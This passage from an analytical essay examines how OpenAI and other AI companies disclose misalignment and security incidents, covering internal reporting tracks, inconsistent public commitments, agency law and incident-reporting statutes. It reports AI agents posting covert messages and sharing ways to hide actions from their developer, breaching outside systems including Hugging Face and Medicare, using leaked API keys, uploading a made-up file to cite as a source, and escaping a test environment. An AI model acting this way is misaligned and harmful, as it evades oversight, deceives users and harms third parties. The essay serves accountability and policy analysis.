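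Silence also meant nobody outside was looking for more cases. After the report was published, volunteers kept finding other sites that the agents had used. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites, and Slade Byrd told the magazine that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period his group had studied.

The wiki incident was arguably a security incident from the start. According to the researchers, some agents tried to tamper with the site as well as write on it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, regarded this as attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed, according to the Reuters story on NDTV. If Olejnik was right, OpenAI would normally have followed the security playbook, and it should have contacted the wiki's operators.

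OpenAI said in the same statement that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm. But according to the article, a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category, and reports under the code go to officials, not to the public. OpenAI was therefore largely right that a standard was missing, but it could have emailed the wiki's moderator without one.

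The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it "failed to notice" nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks, which is a question about monitoring in May and June. If Reuters' sources are right, officials who knew about the wiki in August told nobody outside, a second failure that better monitoring wouldn't have prevented.

### The three tracks

On 16 September, eleven days after its statement, OpenAI published new rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six earlier cases. The company admitted that its past disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the system card for a new model.

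Any OpenAI employee may now flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should publish the case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

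They put each case on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** there is no fixed limit. This track is for complex cases, which may require OpenAI to notify third parties or carry out a broader safety review.

Six business days are at least eight calendar days, and 12 are at least 16. Either would be a large improvement. One of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework was from October 2025, when a model couldn't find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited the file. OpenAI disclosed this about 11 months later, even though it introduced the six cases as behaviour from "the last six months".

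The larger investigation track is the weak point because it sets no deadline. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track, according to Varghese, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. So when a member of Katy Gallagher's staff asked whether the Medicare breach had a six-day or a 12-day limit, the answer was probably neither. A repeat of the wiki incident could also end up on this track, because the agents wrote on someone else's website, so OpenAI may have responded to criticism of that incident with a framework that sets no deadline for a similar one.

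It is reasonable to allow more time before publishing these cases, because revealing the details of a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites attacks, and an outside organisation may want to finish its own checks first, as Services Australia did. Neither reason justifies delaying a private message to the affected party, so a separate and much shorter limit for that message would deal with most of the problem. Kwon's promise in October to notify affected parties immediately is a step towards such a limit. OpenAI also says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete.

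It isn't always obvious which cases involve a third party. In another of the six, a model looking for a company's earnings searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for API keys that people had exposed by accident. An API key works much like a password for a program. ITPro reports that the model used the keys without authorisation. The owners of those keys look like affected parties, even though the question was only about earnings.

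The framework gives safety and alignment staff more say than they seem to have had over the wiki, and OpenAI says it favours transparency when the significance of a case is uncertain. But legal and security obligations can still delay publication, so lawyers keep considerable influence over the timing. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership. This helps when a middle manager is withholding bad news, but less so when the leaders themselves want to keep quiet, as Reuters' sources suggested some officials did in August.

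The new tracks also leave the older procedures in place. The Medicare intrusion involved a flaw in another party's software, a breach of another party's system and a misaligned agent, so it arguably fell under the disclosure policy, both incident plans and the misalignment framework. A company that has to choose one label for such a case will neglect whatever the other procedures would have covered. It would do better to give the case a single owner, who asks on the first day whether a flaw is still unfixed, whether anyone outside the company was affected, whether a law could require a report, and whether researchers can learn something new from the behaviour. Each "yes" would bring in another team, while the teams already involved stayed on the case.

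### Other companies

OpenAI's arrangements may not be typical. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separate policies for outgoing and incoming vulnerability reports. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic has also agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Embedded evaluators may notice incidents that a company's own staff miss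 or play down, but the terms of their access determine whether they can tell anyone.

Other AI companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened. Google has revealed that its AI escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems, according to a *New York Times* article published in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. These cases provide evidence about timing but little about who made the decisions. The evidence here doesn't establish who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. To compare them with OpenAI, it would be useful to know who may open a case, who can decide against reporting it, who sends the report and what the deadline is.

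### Do written procedures describe what happens?

A company's published procedures may show how it wants to look rather than how it acts, and OpenAI's record gives this concern some support. According to the *New York Times* article, two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and added no safeguards. Independent researchers said that OpenAI had at first disregarded the security flaws they reported. A spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and acted immediately on the researchers' reports.

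Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called both replies inadequate. According to his office's follow-up letter to OpenAI, which draws on investigators' reports about the Hugging Face breach, agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the tests continue each time. Detection worked on those two dates but triage failed, and rules about external reporting have no effect if nobody opens a case after an alert.

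The person formally responsible for a decision may also not be the one who usually makes it. Employees told the *New York Times* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman is not closely involved. If so, it is a little more likely that Altman did not know about the Medicare intrusion when he met Richard Marles in September.

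Still, the procedures seem to have made some difference. In the same summer, OpenAI had a playbook for security incidents and disclosed the Hugging Face breach within a day of starting its response. It had no such playbook for misalignment and said nothing about the wiki until outsiders did. The comparison is rough, because the Hugging Face breach was more serious and its victim was a well-known company that could have announced the breach itself. The Medicare case weakens the comparison further, since OpenAI's security team handled that intrusion and still took at least 29 days to send an email. The incident's label seems to have determined the team and the mailbox, while the speed depended on how urgent the people involved thought it was.

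Outsiders could judge OpenAI's practice better if each misalignment report gave the dates when staff detected the incident, flagged it, assigned it to a track and notified anyone affected. A reader could then see whether a delay came from monitoring, triage or the decision to publish. Casar has asked for the underlying logs and says that OpenAI has not released them.

Reporting also depends on whether employees feel safe using their right to flag a case. OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers in 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They dispute this. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns treats the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. An employee who flags a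 case, loses the internal appeal and then tells an outside researcher about it could well break that rule.

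## What happens to commitments when several people speak for one organisation?

OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion on 9 September 2026, San Francisco time, about four weeks after documenting it. On the same day, the company's chief global affairs officer published an essay on AI law, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane argued, without mentioning Australia, that companies should have to give affected parties "prompt written notice" when a model gets round another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses its protected systems.

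Lehane broke no promise, because he was describing a law OpenAI wanted, not its current practice. He may not have known about the intrusion, or may have known that the email was about to go out. Either way, an Australian official who read both messages would have struggled to tell how quickly OpenAI thought it should notify people.

Commitments become inconsistent or go unmet for four main reasons. Teams use one word for different things, speakers don't know what their colleagues have said, people promise work that they don't control, and companies sometimes tell different audiences different things on purpose. Not knowing what a colleague said is nearly always an error, but differing definitions and promises about other people's work can be either errors or strategy.

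### One word, two definitions

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to make its own decisions about dangerous models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws such as California's. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the *Preparedness Framework* "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

The Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be well above the legal threshold but would not come close to meeting OpenAI's own definition.

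OpenAI chose this arrangement and discloses it, so it counts as a strategy. It is a fairly sensible one, because legislators set their own thresholds and a company may want different ones for its own purposes. The mistake would be for an executive to assure a minister that no model poses a catastrophic risk when neither of them knows which definition the executive is using.

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment. That statement is harder to classify. It was defensible, since the reporting rules in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, may not cover such a case. But "misalignment" is a researchers' term, and an official who knew only the code's legal term, "serious incident", could easily have read the statement as a denial that OpenAI had any duty to report. OpenAI added that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory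 agencies worldwide" but didn't name them. The Next Web asked whether they included the EU's AI Office, which receives reports under the code.

Google had a similar dispute in 2025 over the word "release". In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release and that documentation would follow when it became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a separate safety pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Product staff have good reasons to label a model experimental, but if that label also determines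 when a safety promise applies, they can postpone the promise, intentionally or not.

### What colleagues have not heard

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. The day after the shootings, company officials met a representative of the provincial government. They had arranged the meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible Canadian office, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). On 12 February OpenAI asked the province how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and the province's director of policing put the company in touch. The province says OpenAI told no member of the government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

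An RCMP spokesman confirmed that OpenAI did contact investigators after the attack, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI’s Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) notes that the shooter's name was already public by then. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the failure to report in 2025 a "colossal, horrific mistake" but credited the company with coming forward afterwards.

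It's unclear whether the people at the meeting on 11 February knew about the account. If they didn't, OpenAI had the same internal problem that may explain Altman's meeting with Richard Marles in September. If they did, they could argue that evidence about a murder should go to the police, not to officials who deal with investment. But then they could have asked for the police contact that day instead of the next.

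The request also suggests that OpenAI had a procedure for referring users to the police but no contact at the force that polices most of British Columbia. In June 2025, about a dozen employees debated a referral, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources, and the company decided against one. That decision did not result from the missing contact.

OpenAI's reaction to the wiki report is another possible case. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it had been "unable to respond to the claims" because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication, and that it was now reviewing them. In its post on X, however, OpenAI treated the episode as something it had already assessed. Both statements can be true, since a company may know of an episode and still need to read a report about it. But someone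 who saw only the first would probably think OpenAI had just found out about the episode. Perhaps two teams wrote the statements without consulting each other, or one team worded the press statement very carefully.

Organisational researchers call people who link an organisation to outsiders *boundary spanners*. *Boundary Spanning Roles and Organization Structure* (Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker, 1977), which offers hypotheses rather than data, argues that these people bring information in and represent the organisation to others. They also filter what they pass on, because no organisation could cope with everything its outside contacts tell it. Their colleagues therefore receive conclusions and can't easily check the information behind them.

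In *Boundary Spanning Individuals*, Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan (1981) asked professionals at a high-technology company whom they talked to about their work, and compared their contacts inside and outside their units. The people who effectively brought in outside information had strong connections on both sides and were regarded as competent by their colleagues; outside contacts alone were not enough. The study covered technical information in one company, so it doesn't show how promises are passed on. But it suggests that a policy director with excellent contacts in a ministry and few in the security department could make a promise that the engineers never hear about.

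### Promises that someone else has to keep

OpenAI representatives met Canadian ministers in Ottawa on 24 February. According to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety measures". Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent her letter of commitments. Castanet's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings* reports that Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying them out. He met Altman on 4 March to press for one.

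The promise of a direct police contact, which the ministers had requested, changed as different people described it.

| Date in 2026 | Who described it | What OpenAI promised or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | O'Leary | Direct points of contact with "Canadian law enforcement authorities" |
| 4 March | Solomon, after meeting Altman | A direct point of contact with the RCMP |
| 25 September | Solomon's office | Direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre |

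Canada has many municipal police forces, and Ontario and Quebec have provincial ones, so O'Leary's version was the broadest. The narrower arrangement may work just as well if the RCMP passes referrals on promptly. A commitment can narrow in this way without anyone breaking it. O'Leary described an aim, Altman agreed to something more specific, and investigators and police presumably set up what was practical.

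Altman also accepted obligations that were not in the letter. According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), he agreed to give Solomon a report on new systems for identifying dangerous users, and to apply the company's new standards to cases it had flagged in the past. If the review found cases that OpenAI should have referred, the company would report them to the RCMP. Someone other than Altman then had to search old conversations, reconsider earlier decisions and write up the results.

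Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* quotes a statement from Solomon's office saying that by September OpenAI had undertaken the review and strengthened its assessment of threats. The office thought it "premature" to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still examining OpenAI's practices. On this evidence, OpenAI kept at least part of its promise. It would help to know how many old cases the company passed to the police.

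O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025, which was arguably the most useful part of the letter, more so than the contact. The revised criteria no longer depend on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, so the change addresses the reason for the silence. A litigator might have wanted to cut O'Leary's statement, and British Columbia sued OpenAI seven months later.

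One of Altman's promises, to apologise to Tumbler Ridge, needed little from his staff. He made it to Eby on 5 March. Eby said that the company would work on the wording with the town's mayor to avoid retraumatising residents, and that he had promised not to speak for Altman about Altman's feelings. The apology came about seven weeks later, and Eby called it necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

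The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, shows how executives can commit their staff to work on a much larger scale. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The signatories included the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The single page describes four layers of oversight:

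- technical controls that monitor models and stop them from hacking into outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Researchers and engineers have to build the controls, and other people have to check them. The board committee is an odd thing for an executive to promise, since its purpose is to oversee the executives. Brockman could ask OpenAI's directors to set one up, but the committee would not be independent if he could also guarantee its behaviour. He was still a reasonable choice to sign, given his reported role in the company's daily security decisions.

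The companies also had to decide what they had agreed to. The Accord establishes no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two signatories could both comply while doing very different things. Deadlines came only on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December. Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor, but hardly enough for the auditor to find much. The companies "committed" to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

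Executives are supposed to make promises for other people to carry out, so signing the Accord was not in itself a mistake, but it was one if they didn't first ask whether their staff could do the work. Leaving the standard vague could also be strategic, because it gives each company more say over whether it has complied.

### Telling different audiences different things

In her February letter, O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI was "committed to an ongoing partnership with federal and provincial governments". That month, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office says in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that OpenAI didn't comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce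 documents. By 30 October, OpenAI had gone to court to challenge the order.

The provincial government had no more success. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to show officials the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The RCMP, by contrast, said every company that received its legal requests had complied.

Lawyers would probably see these positions as consistent. The police were investigating a crime and used legal powers to get evidence, whereas the province was preparing a lawsuit and the commissioner's powers were open to challenge. The commissioner is also independent of the government, so a partnership with the province doesn't have to include the commissioner's office. Protecting users' conversations is a legitimate aim too. But a resident of Tumbler Ridge who read "ongoing partnership" would not have expected a court case over documents about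 the shooting.

The court challenge was certainly deliberate, but there is no good evidence that O'Leary chose her words to mislead anyone, and she may not have known about the commissioner's request. So although the company's conduct towards each body was strategic, the mismatch between the letter and the litigation could have been an accident.

Some apparent contradictions are differences of emphasis. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Less than three weeks later, Brockman signed a voluntary accord with a president who favoured what he called "self-policing". Lehane had already written that voluntary industry standards would complement mandatory rules, not replace them. Each audience heard the part it was more likely to welcome, though both parts were public.

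Researchers have long argued that this kind of inconsistency can be useful to an organisation. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) observed that organisations adopt formal policies partly because society expects them to. If the policies don't fit the daily work, managers may keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. This lets staff carry on as before while outsiders see a respectable policy. The paper is theoretical, and its examples come mostly from earlier research.

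Drawing on case studies of Swedish public bodies, Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing incompatible demands can meet one by what it says, another by what it decides and a third by what it does. He did not regard this simply as a moral failing. A local council whose voters want both lower taxes and better services may be unable to act consistently and keep everyone's support.

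In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested part of the idea with several years of records from large American companies. Investors responded well when companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, but some companies then bought few or none. This happened more often where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where the company's leaders had experience of adopting policies without carrying them out or had connections to other companies that had done so. Share purchases are much easier to count than safety work, so the results may not transfer neatly. If they do, they are a reason to prefer an independent board committee to another promise from the chief executive.

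### Should a company speak with one voice?

Many specialists in corporate communication recommend a single consistent message. Customers, journalists and officials compare what they hear, and a contradiction makes them doubt everything else. In *Principles of Corporate Communication* (1995), Cees van Riel proposed a looser version in which departments write their own messages from agreed "common starting points".

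Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and George Cheney (2008), in *Corporate Communications*, doubted that an organisation could speak with one voice, or that it always should. Large organisations contain real disagreements, audiences interpret the same words differently, and tight control can stop staff from responding to local concerns or raising inconvenient facts. Their book critically synthesises theory and cases, but they did not measure whether organisations with several voices do better.

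*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports experiments in which consumers received conflicting information about a company's social responsibility. They saw more hypocrisy when the company's statement came before news of its bad behaviour than when it came after. When the statement came first, more abstract wording reduced the damage. These results may not apply to regulators, who can ask follow-up questions, but they give press officers an uncomfortable incentive to be vague, since a vague promise may do less damage than a precise one if the company fails to keep it.

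I think people who speak for the same organisation should agree on facts, dates and promises, because an official can't plan around two different deadlines, but their opinions can differ. If a safety researcher tells an AI safety institute that a test was weak while the press office calls it encouraging, the institute learns something from the disagreement. A company that requires everyone to say the same thing about both facts and opinions will fix some contradictions but also hide some warnings.

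### When a promise binds the organisation

If an employee makes a promise, courts in common-law countries generally ask whether that person had authority to speak for the company. An employee has *actual authority* if the company gave permission, either explicitly or by giving the person a job that normally includes such decisions. An employee has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes the company gave permission because of something the company did, such as giving the person a senior title. The employee's own claim to have permission isn't enough. The American Law Institute sets out both tests in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006).

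In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the English Court of Appeal held a bank to an offer of finance made by its Manchester manager, even though the company seeking the finance knew he could not approve the deal himself. He had written to offer it as though head office had agreed, and the court found that a manager in his position had apparent authority to pass on head office's decisions. A minister's adviser who hears from an AI company's local manager that "San Francisco has signed this off" might similarly be entitled to believe it, even if head office has not approved anything.

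A speaker's authority determines only whether a promise is the organisation's or the speaker's own. O'Leary wrote on OpenAI's letterhead as a vice president, so the company could hardly say that she spoke only for herself. But a contract usually also requires an exchange and an intention to be legally bound, and a letter of assurances to a minister may have neither. Canada would therefore probably find it hard to sue if OpenAI contacted the police late.

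Someone who reasonably relied on a promise and lost out may also have a legal claim, and a consumer regulator may treat a false public assurance as deceptive. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", but the US Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Another law firm's article, Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), says voluntary commitments can come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign. Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, may therefore be less protected than it seems.

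Governments are often harder to hold to a promise than companies are. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a federal insurer had told Idaho farmers that their whole wheat crop was insurable, but the regulations excluded most of it. When the crop was lost, the US Supreme Court refused to make the government pay. People who deal with the US government bear the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. A company that gets a promise of confidentiality from one agency should therefore ask whether that agency can commit the others.

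### A register of commitments

A company could keep a list of everything it has promised to outsiders, with a named owner for each item. Larch, the fictional company from earlier, might record its head of government affairs' call to the minister like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | Tell the government within 48 hours of finding another such case |
| Made by, to and how | Head of government affairs, to the minister, by phone on Thursday |
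| Definition | "Such case" means an agent entering an outside system without permission |
| Clock starts | When any employee flags the case |
| Owner | Head of security, who accepted the task on Thursday afternoon |
| Proof of delivery | Times of the flag and of the message to the government |

The owner of a commitment has to control the people who will do the work, and has to accept the entry in the register. Otherwise the register only records that government affairs made a promise on security's behalf. Ideally the head of security would agree before government affairs speaks to the minister, but ministers sometimes want an answer sooner.

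American nuclear power companies have used something similar for decades. In a 1999 guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association, defined a regulatory commitment as an explicit written statement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the company will take a specific action. The guide also explains how a company may change a commitment and when it should tell the regulator. The commission has instructed its staff to audit plants' systems about every three years. This shows that registers are practical, but nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar plants with and without one. The guide's definition leaves out spoken promises, so an AI company that copied it would miss Larch's phone call and much of what Altman agreed to in March.

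A register would help most with delegated promises and with colleagues who haven't heard about a commitment. OpenAI's investigators could have found O'Leary's four sets of commitments and Altman's additions in one place. Lawyers preparing to fight the privacy order would have seen the words "ongoing partnership" and might have told the province in advance why they were going to court. Writing down definitions would also show that a promise about "catastrophic" risk could mean 50 deaths or thousands.

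It would not have helped at the meeting on 11 February, because the missing information was about an incident, not a promise. Executives and policy staff need a separate briefing on open incident cases before they meet officials. It also would not have sped up the email to Services Australia, because OpenAI had apparently not yet promised Australia anything about notification.

A register also creates a record that a plaintiff may obtain in a lawsuit. Some managers will respond by promising less, or by making their promises too vague to need an entry. Even an accurate register can't stop an executive from deliberately telling two audiences different things. But it would make it harder for him to claim later that he didn't know, provided that somebody outside his control, such as the board committee or an external auditor, can read the entries.

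## Which laws require incident reports, to whom, and when does the clock start?

OpenAI's letter to Canada and the White House Accord were voluntary promises, but several laws now require AI companies to report certain incidents. These laws cover fewer incidents than most people would expect, and they differ on when a company counts as knowing about one. When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, older laws on personal data and computer security can also apply, and their duties often fall on that organisation rather than on the AI company.

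The table compares the main duties. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Time allowed | Content of the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information, possible corrective measures |
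| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | As Article 55, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | As Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | At most 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | May be incomplete at first |
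| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | As California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Date, why it qualifies, short description |
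| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Nature and scale, likely consequences, response, a contact |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | National cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, both from awareness | Whether a malicious act is suspected, possible effects abroad |
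| US CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief, once a final rule applies | For the final rule to settle |

### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable models on the European market) must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A serious incident is one that results in death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *Recital 115*, the duty applies whether the development or the use of a model causes the incident.

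The Act doesn't say how many days a provider has. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does, and the number depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from secure storage.
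- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law.

The code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still obey Article 55, but they have to work out for themselves what "undue delay" means.

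The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that harmed nobody was not a serious incident and didn't have to be reported. That argument seems weak, because it would leave the five-day deadline with little purpose. Many break-ins also expose personal data, which may infringe a law that protects fundamental rights and so meet the Act's definition anyway.

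Harm that a model causes indirectly can also be reportable. In draft guidelines on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the way it did without the malfunction, and it includes secondary effects. The draft concerns high-risk systems, but the code also covers harm that a model leads to "directly or indirectly".

Signatories to the code don't need to finish investigating before they report. If a signatory lacks some of the required information, it notes the gap in its report. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Wanting more facts, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, would therefore not be a good reason to miss a deadline under the code.

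Lawyers may still hesitate to put an incomplete account in writing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, says the Commission's position is that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The financial argument for reporting is stronger, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

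Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The latest deadlines are two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so Article 73 will probably matter little before then. Even afterwards, it would suit a company that sells a recruitment tool better than a laboratory whose research agent breaks into a website.

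### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
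- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

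Of the four categories, only deception can qualify without physical harm or enormous damage. The Medicare intrusion doesn't seem to fit any of them, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The wiki incident comes closer, because the agents shared ways to hide their actions from the company. But OpenAI would have had to judge whether their behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company has an interest in deciding that it didn't.

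New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents starting in 2027 but gives them until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

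All three states give developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must report it to an "appropriate" authority, which may be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and has to choose which one.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these penalties. A European fine could reach hundreds of millions, so a company that ranks its deadlines by the size of the possible fine will put the EU deadline first.

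The American reports are short. Developers may amend them later but don't have to, whereas the EU code requires regular updates. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws but will publish anonymised summaries, with California starting in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

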